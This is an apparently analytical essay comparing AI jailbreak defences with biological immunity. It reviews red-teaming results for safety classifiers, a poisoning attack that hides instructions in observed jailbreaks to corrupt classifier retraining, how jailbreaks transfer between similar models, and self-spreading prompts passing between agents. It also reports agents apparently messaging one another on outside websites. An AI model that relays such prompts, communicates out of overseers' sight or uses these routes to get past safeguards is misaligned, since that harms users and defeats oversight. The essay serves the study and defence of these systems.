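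On the first attempt, attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests stopped. The attacker's memory seems to have mattered more than the number of attempts. On three of the tasks, where all attackers had 15 attempts per contest, those that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests and those that couldn't won none of 36.

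Giving the defender a memory, by contrast, made attacks less successful. In another test on three tasks, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started afresh each time and 17 of 54 when it could see the whole exchange. With instructions written for a continuing conversation, they won only 8 of 54. A real attacker would avoid this handicap by starting a new chat, unless the developer linked the chats through the user's account.

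Jain and colleagues also replayed 62 successful attacks, three times each, against the same models on which the attacks had first worked. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials. The models had learned nothing in between, so the failed replays presumably reflect chance variation in the models' answers and the stricter test of success applied to replays.

### Learning from a few examples

Developers can give a defence something like memory by training it on attacks they have observed. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed doing this quickly and automatically. It argued that no defence had proved unbreakable, so developers should watch for new jailbreaks and try to block a whole class of them after seeing only a few examples.

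The process begins by multiplying the examples. A language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes another prompt in the same style with a different harmful request. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 such prompts for each of six jailbreaking strategies, and compared five ways of using them:

- A language model writes text patterns that filter out the jailbreaks without catching harmless prompts.
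- A safety classifier receives further training on the jailbreaks and on harmless prompts.
- A simpler classifier learns to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning.
- A safety classifier sees the five most similar known jailbreaks alongside each new prompt.
- A language model writes a passage that the system adds to users' prompts to neutralise the attack.

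Training a safety classifier further worked best. After training on one example of each strategy, the classifier reduced the attack success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on unfamiliar variants, such as a different cipher. It blocked hardly any more harmless prompts than before. The text patterns also did well against familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect against the variants than the classifier did, as expected of a defence that recognises wording.

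About 12% of attacks, familiar and unfamiliar combined, succeeded when the classifier trained only on repeated copies of the observed jailbreaks, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full set of generated prompts.

In epidemiological terms, the 15-fold reduction measures cross-protection between closely related attacks. The unfamiliar variants all came from the six strategies that the classifier had already seen, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would block a completely new one. Nobody had adapted the variants to the updated classifier, either.

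Anthropic now uses the method, and its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier set of classifiers. The company split the prompts by date and trained a new classifier on many variants of the earlier half. The success rate of attacks from the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. This is close to a direct test of memory, but the later attackers had faced the old classifiers, so they had no reason to avoid the attacks used to train the new one.

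Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and testing it another hour or two. Deploying a classifier can add days, and Anthropic says it can often finish such a fix in one to ten days. An attack that exposes a more basic weakness may require a new kind of defence, which could take weeks or months.

The update also raised the share of harmless material that the classifier flagged, from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Similarly, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after Amazon's report flags more harmless coding requests.

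A defence can learn only from attacks that somebody notices. Anthropic looks for them by running slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, paying $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. The self-training detector of Piet and colleagues could also learn only from attacks that were noticed. An infection, in contrast, usually exposes the infected person's immune system to the pathogen.

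### Blocking attacks that nobody has used

Developers can also train a classifier before any attack happens. *Constitutional Classifiers* starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to allow and block. The list might allow explanations of school chemistry but block instructions for purifying restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training writes requests and answers in each category. Other programs translate and paraphrase these or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The classifiers train on all this material, along with harmless prompts. They therefore learn mainly to recognise forbidden content in many disguises, without first needing an example from an attacker. This is closer to innate immunity, which reacts to features common to many pathogens, than to immune memory.

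Anthropic tested the classifiers by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system to find its weaknesses. In the first round, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No single jailbreak got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But this prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a real product.

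A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude with safety training alone, and less than 5% succeeded with the classifiers added. The tests included thousands of attempts that used techniques missing from the training data, some of them entirely new. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

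In February 2025, Anthropic opened a system guarded by *Constitutional Classifiers* to the public for a week. The 339 people who got past at least the first of its eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout, so only the attackers could keep learning. The result shows how long a defence based on written rules lasted without any memory of past attacks, against people who, unlike real attackers, could check their answers with an automatic grader.

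Anthropic later found that attackers could split or disguise a request so that neither the input classifier nor the output classifier recognised it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier, developed in response, that judges each answer together with the request that produced it. Further versions reduced the computation needed by screening all traffic with a small program and sending only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. In the table, an attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

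| System | Red-teaming attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost relative to first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with a screen that reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

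Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours attacking the newest system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, its low vulnerability rate is based on the discovery of only one vulnerability. If it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, that many attempts would be expected to find three or four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The clearer gain is that the newest system costs far less to run without being obviously weaker.

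A long search can miss a universal jailbreak. Participants in the paid programme found none for the two-stage system in the third row, but experts outside it did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The automated search that Zhu and colleagues tested also got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers nearly every time.

Broad protection is easiest when the developer is willing to block a lot of harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company later narrowed the block by rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%.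 Fable 5 still doesn't answer questions in areas such as virology and toxicology that could help with either medicine or weapons.

### Poisoning the memory

A defence that learns from attacks gives attackers some influence over what it learns. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a prompt injection against the step in which a language model generates more jailbreaks from observed ones to update the defence. Instructions hidden in some of the observed jailbreaks made the model write misleading training examples.

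When the misleading examples made up 1% of the training data, the classifier blocked up to 100% of harmless prompts of a chosen kind, such as multiple-choice questions. In another test, it blocked 98% of questions about professional law but few about most other subjects. An attacker could use this to make a service useless for one group of customers, or to push the developer into relaxing the classifier for everyone.

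Other examples had the reverse effect and taught the classifier to treat a feature the attacker chose as a sign of safety. It then missed up to 96% of harmful requests with that feature added. It also missed more than half of one type of jailbreak that its latest training had covered. The attacker didn't need access to the training data, since 18 doctored jailbreaks were enough to reach the 1%.

Huang and colleagues ran these experiments with Meta's Llama Guard 4 as the classifier and Google's Gemini models to generate more examples. They did not attack any company's actual updating process, which may have further checks. They also tested two protections. The first, a model that screened incoming jailbreaks, missed 10.3% of the doctored ones. The second, a generating model trained to ignore hidden instructions, did better and cut the share of law questions blocked from 98% to zero. But the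 hidden instructions were fixed and handwritten, and the researchers expect an adaptive attack to work better.

They conclude that a rapidly updated defence can't adapt quickly, treat harmless prompts correctly and resist manipulation all at once. That may be too strong, given how well the second protection worked, but updating quickly leaves less time to check the training data.

Similarly, some people develop rheumatic fever after a throat infection with certain streptococci, and their immune system attacks their own tissues. Each case harms one patient, whereas a poisoned classifier would fail for everyone who relied on it.

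### One memory for all users

Specificity is the part of the biological model that holds up best. Training on an attack protects well against the same attack, less well against similar ones, and perhaps not at all against different ones. Jain and colleagues found a clear example when they added a paragraph telling defenders to trust their original task over later additions that contradicted it. On two tasks where attackers had relied on false claims of authority, the attackers' wins fell from 13 and 10 out of 45 to zero. On the password task, attackers won 18 of 45 contests with or without the paragraph.

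Protection against new kinds of attack is less certain. Anthropic says defending against one category of jailbreak can also protect against entirely new ones, and cites the automated tests of its constitutional classifiers. Those tests support the claim for attacks that disguise known forbidden content in a new way, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who can study the finished classifier.

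Retraining can damage a classifier's protection, though the protection doesn't fade with time as some immunity does. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that even training on harmless material can weaken a model's safety training. The Rapid Response experiments weren't designed to detect such forgetting, because the classifier learned from all the strategies together. A better test would be to train the classifier on the strategies one after another, then test it against the first one again.

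Unlike a body, a developer can keep every known attack on file and include it in each round of training. Developers may still accept some loss of protection to keep refusals down. If a classifier learns to block a new attack without refusing more prompts overall, it has to let through something it used to block, ideally harmless prompts it blocked by mistake. Developers can also withdraw protection on purpose, as Anthropic did when it decided that the biology classifier covered too much and revised it.

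The biggest departure from biology is that users don't acquire protection one at a time. Once a developer has updated a classifier everywhere a model is available, someone who has never met the jailbreak has the same protection as someone who used it yesterday. For that model, the immune share p goes from zero to one almost at once. It spends little or no time in the middle range, where some of the biological models predict the fastest escape and where a vaccination campaign can remain for years. (Open-weight models are an exception, because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded.)

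Users of the same model have the same classifier, so they share its gaps as well as its updates. People's antibodies differ, but a jailbreak that gets past the classifier for one user will probably get past it for the rest.

A central memory can also make a jailbreak's advantage temporary, as growing immunity does for a variant of a pathogen, because heavier use makes detection more likely. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of detecting each use of a jailbreak. The chance that it still doesn't know about the jailbreak is 90% after ten uses but below 1% after 500. Developers would then defend against popular jailbreaks sooner than rare ones, much as populations build immunity to common variants sooner. But unlike a single infection, a single detected use can be enough to protect everyone, so attackers have a strong reason to keep a good jailbreak to themselves.

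Until the developer notices and responds, nobody is protected. In May 2025 Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for its protected models would be available on no more than one day in five to ten. Such limited availability might frustrate someone who needs weeks of help with a weapon, the threat Anthropic mainly had in mind. It would do much less to stop someone who needs only one answer. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may not be enough when a single output can cause serious harm.

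## Whether protecting some AI systems protects the others

When a developer updates a classifier, every copy of the protected model benefits, but other companies' models don't change. Herd immunity also helps those without protection of their own, so the AI equivalent would be for defences on Claude and ChatGPT to make jailbreaks less common on models with weak defences.

Whether protecting some AI systems protects the others depends on how attacks spread between them. People spread ordinary jailbreaks and choose which systems to use them on. But some prompts can pass from one AI agent to another without a person's help, and these behave much more like infections.

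### Trying another model

A defended chatbot could protect an undefended one if people seldom pass on jailbreaks that have failed. In the Tensor Trust game they seldom did, so a player who withstood an attack usually blocked one route by which it could have reached other players.

Suppose everyone who gets a certain jailbreak to work recommends it to three people, and each of them tries it on one AI system chosen at random. If 70% of systems block it, it works for 0.9 of the three on average. Each success then leads to less than one more, so the jailbreak dies out. The undefended 30% of systems benefit from this herd immunity because fewer people try the jailbreak on them.

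However, people refused by one system can try another. If each recipient tries up to three systems, the chance that all of them block the jailbreak is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. The jailbreak then works for an average of nearly two of the three recipients, so it spreads. To stop it, about 87% of systems would have to block it, up from 67% when each person tried only one. And if people also recommend a system where the jailbreak works, blocking it everywhere else won't stop it.

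A weakly defended system is often easy to find, because companies defend their models unevenly. Defending some models could therefore increase the number of attacks on the rest. The weak models may even protect the strong ones, the reverse of herd immunity, because someone who can get what they want from Grok has little reason to spend hours on Claude.

Each company sees only its own traffic, so it is hard to tell how often blocked users switch to an undefended model. If that model is less capable, they may get worse help, so defending the most capable models could reduce harm even if the number of successful jailbreaks stays the same. The reduction depends on the task, since weaker models could already match what the Amazon bypass produced.

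### Open-weight models as a reservoir

In epidemiology, a "reservoir" is a population in which a pathogen persists and from which it can infect others, such as wild birds for influenza. Open-weight models look like a reservoir for jailbreaks, since developers can't update downloaded copies, and a jailbreak that works on an old copy will keep working.

The herd-immunity analogy is weaker than it looks, because a virus needs hosts to survive but a jailbreak prompt can sit in an archive for years. People who run an open-weight model can also remove its safety training, and then they don't need a jailbreak.

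Open-weight models matter more as practice targets. An attacker can make thousands of attempts on their own computer without any company noticing, then try the results on a closed model. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) cites an automated attack from 2023 that researchers developed on the open-weight model Vicuna. The attack raised a score for harmful help by about 24% on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1 and PaLM 2. Defending closed models doesn't stop this kind of practice. But an attacker can't practise in private against a classifier that its developer hasn't released, and that classifier may be the main obstacle.

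### Why some jailbreaks transfer

Practising on one model helps an attacker against another only if the attack transfers. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues (2026) studied 33 jailbreaks on 20 open-weight models. Jailbreaks transferred more often when they were stronger against the original model and when the two models had similar internal representations, which are the numbers a model computes from a text as it processes it. The researchers measured this similarity on harmless prompts.

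Jailbreaks might transfer between models with similar representations because those models also had similar safety training. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. They used only harmless material, and transfer still increased. Developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models, so a model and those distilled from it are probably vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks.

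Jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, as DAN does, transferred between models far more often than those written in cipher. Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks in ordinary language exploit something most models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. If so, the jailbreaks that are easiest for people to copy may also be the most likely to work on other models.

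Text jailbreaks often worked on several language models, but two studies found that altered images that jailbroke one model didn't work on others. Gupta and colleagues explain this difference by proposing that attacks on a model's input can transfer, whereas attacks on its internal representations usually can't. Two models can give the same answers with differently arranged representations, like two maps of a city printed at different angles. You can follow the direction "go to the station" with either map, but "go two inches up the page" works only with the map it was written for.

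They prove this for a simple case. Suppose a model's output is

f(x) = w · φ(x),

where φ(x) is its representation of the input x, and w contains the weights that turn this into an answer. A second model computes the same function with its representations rotated. Any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both. But adding δ to the representation changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation.

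If the rotation is random and δ is the most damaging change of its size for the first model, the ratio of δ's effect on the second model to its effect on the first has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√H, where H is the number of dimensions in the representation. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second model is typically under 2% as large, and half the time it goes in the opposite direction.

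Experiments supported the distinction. Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Image changes designed to fool one classifier fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often, but changes to one classifier's internal layers rarely worked on the others. Attacks that inserted numbers directly into one language model also mostly failed on others. Text jailbreaks developed against two models that read both text and images had mixed results on 14 similar models, and a single attack's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Attacks seemed to transfer better between models built on the same language model.

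The two studies are consistent, because Gupta and colleagues also found that attacks on representations could transfer when the representations were closely aligned. The failures to transfer that they found are not very reassuring about ordinary jailbreaks, since a chatbot's users type words and can't insert numbers into its internals. They are more reassuring about altered images.

Similar models can share weaknesses, but protecting one does not protect the others. If Claude learns to block a jailbreak that also works on a similar model, that model remains vulnerable until its own developer responds.

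### Shared weaknesses

When many systems depend on similar models, they may all fail at once. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls this "monoculture collapse", after the growing of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. It cites a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. Agreement was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, and using different companies' models did not prevent it.

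These were ordinary mistakes, and some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so we can't use the study to estimate how often the same jailbreak would work on two models. Still, we would expect models to share mistakes if their representations are as similar as Angell and colleagues found.

Shared weaknesses also matter when one model checks another. Suppose a chatbot fails to refuse 5% of attacks and a separate safety classifier misses 5%. One attack in 400 gets past both if their failures are independent, but one in 20 does if they fail on exactly the same attacks. A classifier built from the same model as the chatbot may therefore add much less protection than separate tests of the two suggest.

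### Prompts that spread by themselves

An AI agent can read messages, save files and write to other agents. If a prompt induces each agent that reads it to pass it on, the chain of transmission runs through the AI systems themselves, and epidemic models apply almost literally. (News reports also use "AI worm" for something else, malware that uses an AI model to adapt as it moves between computers, such as the prototype that Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, describes.)

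Researchers demonstrated self-spreading prompts in 2024, including an "AI worm" described by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues explain in *Mind Viruses* (2026) that these early attacks relied on memory systems that stored incoming text or images exactly, so the software did the copying and the agent didn't have to be persuaded.

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an altered image instead of text. They simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. In each round, half the agents each chose an image from memory and asked a partner about it, and the partner saved the image. They designed the altered image so that agents would keep choosing it and produce harmful text when they did. In the largest simulation, they gave it to 1,024 agents at the start to save computation. Within about 30 rounds, nearly all of the million agents were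 producing the harmful text.

If c is the share of agents that carry the image, it changes over time according to

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

Here β is the chance that a carrier infects an uninfected agent when it asks that agent a question, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round, which happens when newer images push the altered one out of its memory. The first term is halved because a carrier asks the questions in only half its chats. The image dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise, the share of carriers settles at 1 − 2γ/β.

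A carrier surrounded by uninfected agents infects β/2 others per round and remains a carrier for 1/γ rounds on average, so

R0 = β/(2γ).

Gu and colleagues did not model agents with permanent protection, but their equation is easy to extend. If a share p of agents can neither catch nor pass on the image, the first term becomes βc(1 − p − c)/2. The image then dies out if

p ≥ 1 − 2γ/β,

which is the usual herd-immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, R0 is 4 and 75% of agents need protection. The table shows what happens to the others at lower levels.

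| Share of agents protected | Agents infected by each early carrier | Long-run share of unprotected agents infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 75% |
| 25% | 3 | 67% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 70% | 1.2 | 17% |
| 75% | 1 | 0% |

An unprotected agent thus becomes much safer as others gain protection, although nothing about it has changed.

The threshold is higher if agents have more contacts. In one test by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that had saved a self-spreading prompt in the file containing their basic instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings with a new agent. The prompt would spread if each carrier met at least two others. If each met ten, R0 would be 5.5 and the threshold 82%. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack on the popular agent software OpenClaw that spreads from each infected agent to every new one it meets. If each carrier infected 20 others, 95% of agents would need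 protection, slightly more than for measles.

These thresholds assume that agents mix evenly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a fifth of the infected agents caused most of the onward infections. If defenders can identify the best-connected agents, protecting those first could therefore stop an outbreak with fewer protected agents than the formula requires.

Variety among models may not help against a designed attack. Gu and colleagues simulated a population of agents, half running on one model and half on another, and used both models to create the attack image. Almost every agent on each model became infected.

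### Protecting some of the agents

*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a defence against the Agent Smith attack that needs only a few protected agents. The defence is named after the mild disease that people once used to immunise themselves against smallpox. When a protected agent detects suspicious output, it creates a harmless "cure" image that other agents choose over the attack's altered image. Those agents share the cure with each other, so the protection spreads in the same way as the attack.

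The researchers protected 4 of 128 agents, or about 3%. The share of agents infected at the peak fell from at least 99% without the defence to between 55% and 78% with it, depending on the attack. By round 50, no more than about 3% were still infected, and nearly 10% of agents never became infected. Protecting 16 agents lowered the peak to around 40%. The detector judged only about 85% of single replies correctly, but protected agents usually had several chances to recognise the same image.

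This is indirect protection, though it works mostly by treating infected agents and not by preventing infection. The ordinary threshold doesn't apply because the number of immune agents grows during the outbreak. Wu and colleagues show that in their model the altered image eventually disappears if

ε > η,

where ε is the chance that a cured agent cures an infected one when it sends it an image, and η is the chance that an infected agent reinfects a cured one. Immunity is temporary, because an agent becomes vulnerable again if the cure drops out of its memory.

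Papadopoulos and colleagues found a simpler defence against prompts that persuade agents to spread them. In their main test, agents talked in pairs and afterwards remembered only what they had saved in files. The researchers used four prompts that each made agents carry out an unwanted action and pass the prompt on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped all four. Warned agents sometimes persuaded infected ones to delete the prompt from their own instructions.

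The researchers didn't test populations in which only some agents had the warning, so we don't know how many would need it to stop the spread. The number might be well below the usual herd-immunity threshold if warned agents often cured others. Some models needed no warning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the four prompts even when the researchers put them directly into its instructions, whereas GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

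A warning about one route of infection may not protect an agent against others. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026), which proposes a classification of "vaccines" for agents, argues that a vaccine designed to protect an agent's reasoning won't stop an attack through its tools. Anyone calculating a herd-immunity threshold would therefore have to count the protected agents separately for each route.

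### Whether any variants escaped

None of these studies recorded an escape variant arising on its own and spreading through a protected population, but two tested whether someone could create one.

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker obtains the cure image and uses it to develop a new attack. They released the new attack in round 65, after the cure had spread. It infected agents again, but infections peaked much lower than in the first attack, so the cure gave some cross-protection. They argue that a cure exists for any such attack, because the attacker's image must both attract agents and make them produce harmful text, while the defender's only has to attract them. But the defender still has to detect each new attack and make a cure for it, and the experiment covered only one new attack.

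Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to evolve prompts that could overcome the warning. A language model rewrote the prompts over 15 generations, with full records of why earlier versions had failed. None of the more than 150 versions spread beyond the first new agent. The researchers think the warning works so well because the prompts had to contain an explicit request to be passed on, which the warning instructs agents to refuse. The warning resembles a vaccine that targets a part the pathogen needs. However, they tested only Claude Haiku 4.5, and say that a jailbreak that made an agent ignore its instructions might still get past the warning.

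Prompts did evolve among unprotected agents. The researchers passed the four prompts through 20 successive agents, keeping only the copies that spread. Most agents copied the prompts exactly, but some made changes, which accumulated in two of the four prompts. Some altered versions infected new agents more often than the originals did. This is natural selection among prompts, with no human choosing which to copy. But the agents had no warning, so the prompts became better at spreading, not at escaping protection. The setup was also very artificial, because the researchers erased everything except the file that carried the prompt.

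In a separate test, agents passed on prompts that promoted an ideology. The message often weakened as the agents retold it in their own words, but the prompts spread just as well. Selection for spreading therefore doesn't necessarily preserve what made a prompt harmful.

### Self-spreading prompts in real use

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for self-spreading prompts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After removing one large spam campaign, they searched about 700,000 posts from before 18 March 2026 and found around 2,000 apparent attempts. In the clearest case, seven accounts that posted at the same rate posted most of the copies. A few other agents posted it too, but stopped soon after the seven did, so the prompt's reproduction number among ordinary agents was probably below 1. One other prompt lasted slightly longer, possibly because people had taken an interest in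 it. The search relied on suspicious phrases and would have missed subtler prompts.

The researchers got similar results on their own imitation of Moltbook, where none of the prompts they evolved reached a second new agent by persuasion alone. Agents were more suspicious of social media posts than of direct messages, and the other posts distracted them. If most prompts already fail to spread on such platforms, protecting more agents there does little to protect the rest indirectly.

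Companies have found more serious weaknesses before anyone is known to have exploited them widely. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* describes a ChatGPT flaw, found by the security company Radware, that could have let a prompt injection spread like a worm. OpenAI patched it centrally on 16 December 2025, so users didn't have to rely on indirect protection.

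In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack its other models and find their weaknesses, had produced self-replicating prompt injections. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied them into their own emails and files, but only in simulations. OpenAI plans to train future models not to reproduce such prompts. This would protect agents that use those models, and might indirectly protect other agents that exchange messages with them.

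Agents may also have contacts that nobody planned. The same month, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported that agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages and shared data on outside websites to communicate with one another. A threshold based only on approved connections would be too low if the agents have many others.

For now, attackers seldom need a prompt that spreads by itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that agents working together often share a computer, so an attacker who takes over one can reach the rest. On an open social network, an attacker can post the same prompt many times. Herd immunity can't help an undefended agent that the attacker can contact directly. Herd immunity would matter more in a company where outsiders can reach only a few agents and a prompt has to pass through several others to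 reach one with access to something valuable.

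## Whether wide use of a defence, and not the defence alone, makes attackers change

An attacker who meets a strong defence can look for a way past it or attack something else. The choice may depend on how many people use the defended system and on how good the defence is. The herd-immunity analogy depends on this effect of scale, because it implies that the same defence leads to more jailbreaks that escape it when more systems use it.

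### What an attack is worth

A simple formula helps to separate the two. For each target, an attacker can expect

payoff = share of users × chance of getting through × value of a success − cost of the attack.

Suppose 80% of people use an AI system that blocks 90% of attacks, and the other 20% use one that blocks half. If we ignore the resources an attack takes and count each success as worth 1, an attack yields 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 on the popular system and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 on the smaller one. If the popular system blocked only 80% of attacks, an attack on it would yield 0.16, making it the better target. Raising its block rate from 80% to 90% therefore redirects the attacker to the smaller system, where the old attack still works, without producing a variant that escapes the defence.

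The attacker could instead develop a new attack that gets past the popular system's defence half the time. If this costs c, it yields 0.40 − c, which beats redirection when c is below 0.30. More generally, if the well-defended system has a share s of users and the other system has the rest, escape beats redirection when

0.5s − c > 0.5(1 − s), or s > 0.5 + c.

With a cost of 0.1, attackers would move to the weaker system if the stronger one had less than 60% of users, and would work on an escape if it had more. The defence is equally good in both cases, so the difference comes only from the share of users it covers.

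Attackers who can target both systems at once don't have to choose between them. A new attack then adds 0.4s to what they already gain, so it is worth developing once s is above 25%. Scale still matters, because developing an attack takes the same resources however many people it works on.

### Malware for the Mac

O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used a similar model to predict when criminals would start to target Apple's Mac computers. He assumed that antivirus software stopped 80% of new malware on other computers and that Mac users had none. If f is the share of computers that aren't Macs, the two targets are equally attractive when

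0.2f = 1 − f.

This gives an f of 5/6, so criminals should turn to Macs once they make up about 17% of computers.

Attackers turned to Macs sooner than expected. In April 2012, MacSurfer carried an article on Flashback, a program that had infected 700,000 Macs at its peak, when Apple had about 11% of the market. O'Donnell's explanation was that better antivirus software on PCs had made Macs worth attacking at a smaller market share. If that software stops a share d of malware, Macs become worth attacking when their market share reaches (1 − d)/(2 − d). This threshold falls to 6.5% when d is 93%, the lowest detection rate in a test that March.

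However, Apple had passed 6.5% years before, so under the corrected model the attacks should have started years earlier than they did. Apple's market share is also uncertain. Engadget (2011) cited counts of website visits that put Macs at 11.7% to 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries, which is not far from the original threshold.

The model also leaves out the cost of switching, as O'Donnell acknowledged. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* reported that criminals could buy Windows malware on the black market but had to build their own Mac tools, which kept attacks on Macs rare.

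Attackers can still prefer a very well-defended platform if its lead in users is large enough. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) recounts another of O'Donnell's examples, in which Windows has 85% of the market, while Macs have 4% and block 80% of attacks. Criminals would target only Windows until it blocked about 99% of attacks. In Arce's own model, users choose a platform partly for its security, and the ratio of two platforms' market shares settles at the square root of the inverse ratio of their vulnerabilities. A platform must therefore be 16 times less vulnerable than its rival to have four times as many users.

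The Mac is a single case, and it mainly illustrates attackers moving to easier targets. To see whether attackers changed their methods, we need to look at defences that left them no easier target.

### Spam before and after the filters

Email spam comes closer, because spammers wanted to reach as many inboxes as possible and many of them had filters. SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, checks each message against hundreds of rules, many of which look for a particular trick. In 2006 Pu and Webb used these rules to trace which tricks spammers abandoned. Irwin and Friedman report in *Spam Construction Trends* that of the 495 rules in that study, 48% detected tricks that had disappeared or nearly so, 13% detected tricks that persisted, and 39% showed a mixed pattern.

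Irwin and Friedman repeated the analysis on 169,274 spam messages from July 2003 to August 2007 and got 51%, 31% and 18%. They also counted tricks that were hardly ever present as extinct, so the 51% probably overstates the share of tricks that spammers abandoned.

Neither count shows when the filter began to detect each trick. *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (Guerra, Guedes and colleagues) supplied that information by running 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six releases of SpamAssassin. Most tricks became rarer after a release added a rule against them, but some became more common.

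| Feature of the message | Year of the release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Suspicious zeros in the message number | 2003 | 15% | 0% |
| Formatted text without a plain version | 2003 | 28% | 18% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sender with a home-style internet address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

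The last feature may have spread because spammers were moving to networks of hijacked home computers, which were useful even if filters recognised the addresses.

The filter may not have caused the declines, because programmers write rules against whatever is common at the time, and a trick at its most popular is likely to decline anyway. The January 2007 release, for example, was the best of the six and detected over 65% of the spam from 2006, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Pu and Webb dated the decline of one group of tricks, which used formatting code to disguise words, to the end of 2003. SpamAssassin's rules against them arrived in June 2004, so they can't have started the decline, though other filters might have.

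Scale had a clearer effect on the defenders. Guerra and colleagues found that new rules mostly targeted kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, so a kind that stayed rare could escape attention. The spam studies don't compare times or places where different shares of inboxes had the filter, so we can't tell from them whether wider filtering made spammers change faster.

### Waiting until enough computers have the patch

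Software patches offer a better test, because a patch stays the same while the share of computers that have it grows. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, argue that criminals who attack computers in bulk avoid unnecessary work. They keep using an old exploit, here a piece of code that takes advantage of a software flaw, until too few vulnerable computers are left to make it worthwhile. If N computers start out vulnerable and owners patch them at a steady rate λ, the number still vulnerable after time t is

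N × e^(−λt).

Developing a new exploit has a large fixed cost, so the attacker waits until few enough computers remain vulnerable to the existing one. The attacker waits longer when more computers are still vulnerable.

Allodi and colleagues tested this on attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers, each for up to three years. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a different flaw than a repeat of the old attack only after about 800 days. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, not on the passage of time or on when the flaw became known.

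This is probably the best evidence that attackers respond to how widely people use a defence. If the patch's existence alone had made them change, they would have changed much sooner. But the researchers could not observe the attackers' costs or profits. An update also creates a new version of the software, so attackers may write a new exploit to reach that version's users rather than to get round the patch.

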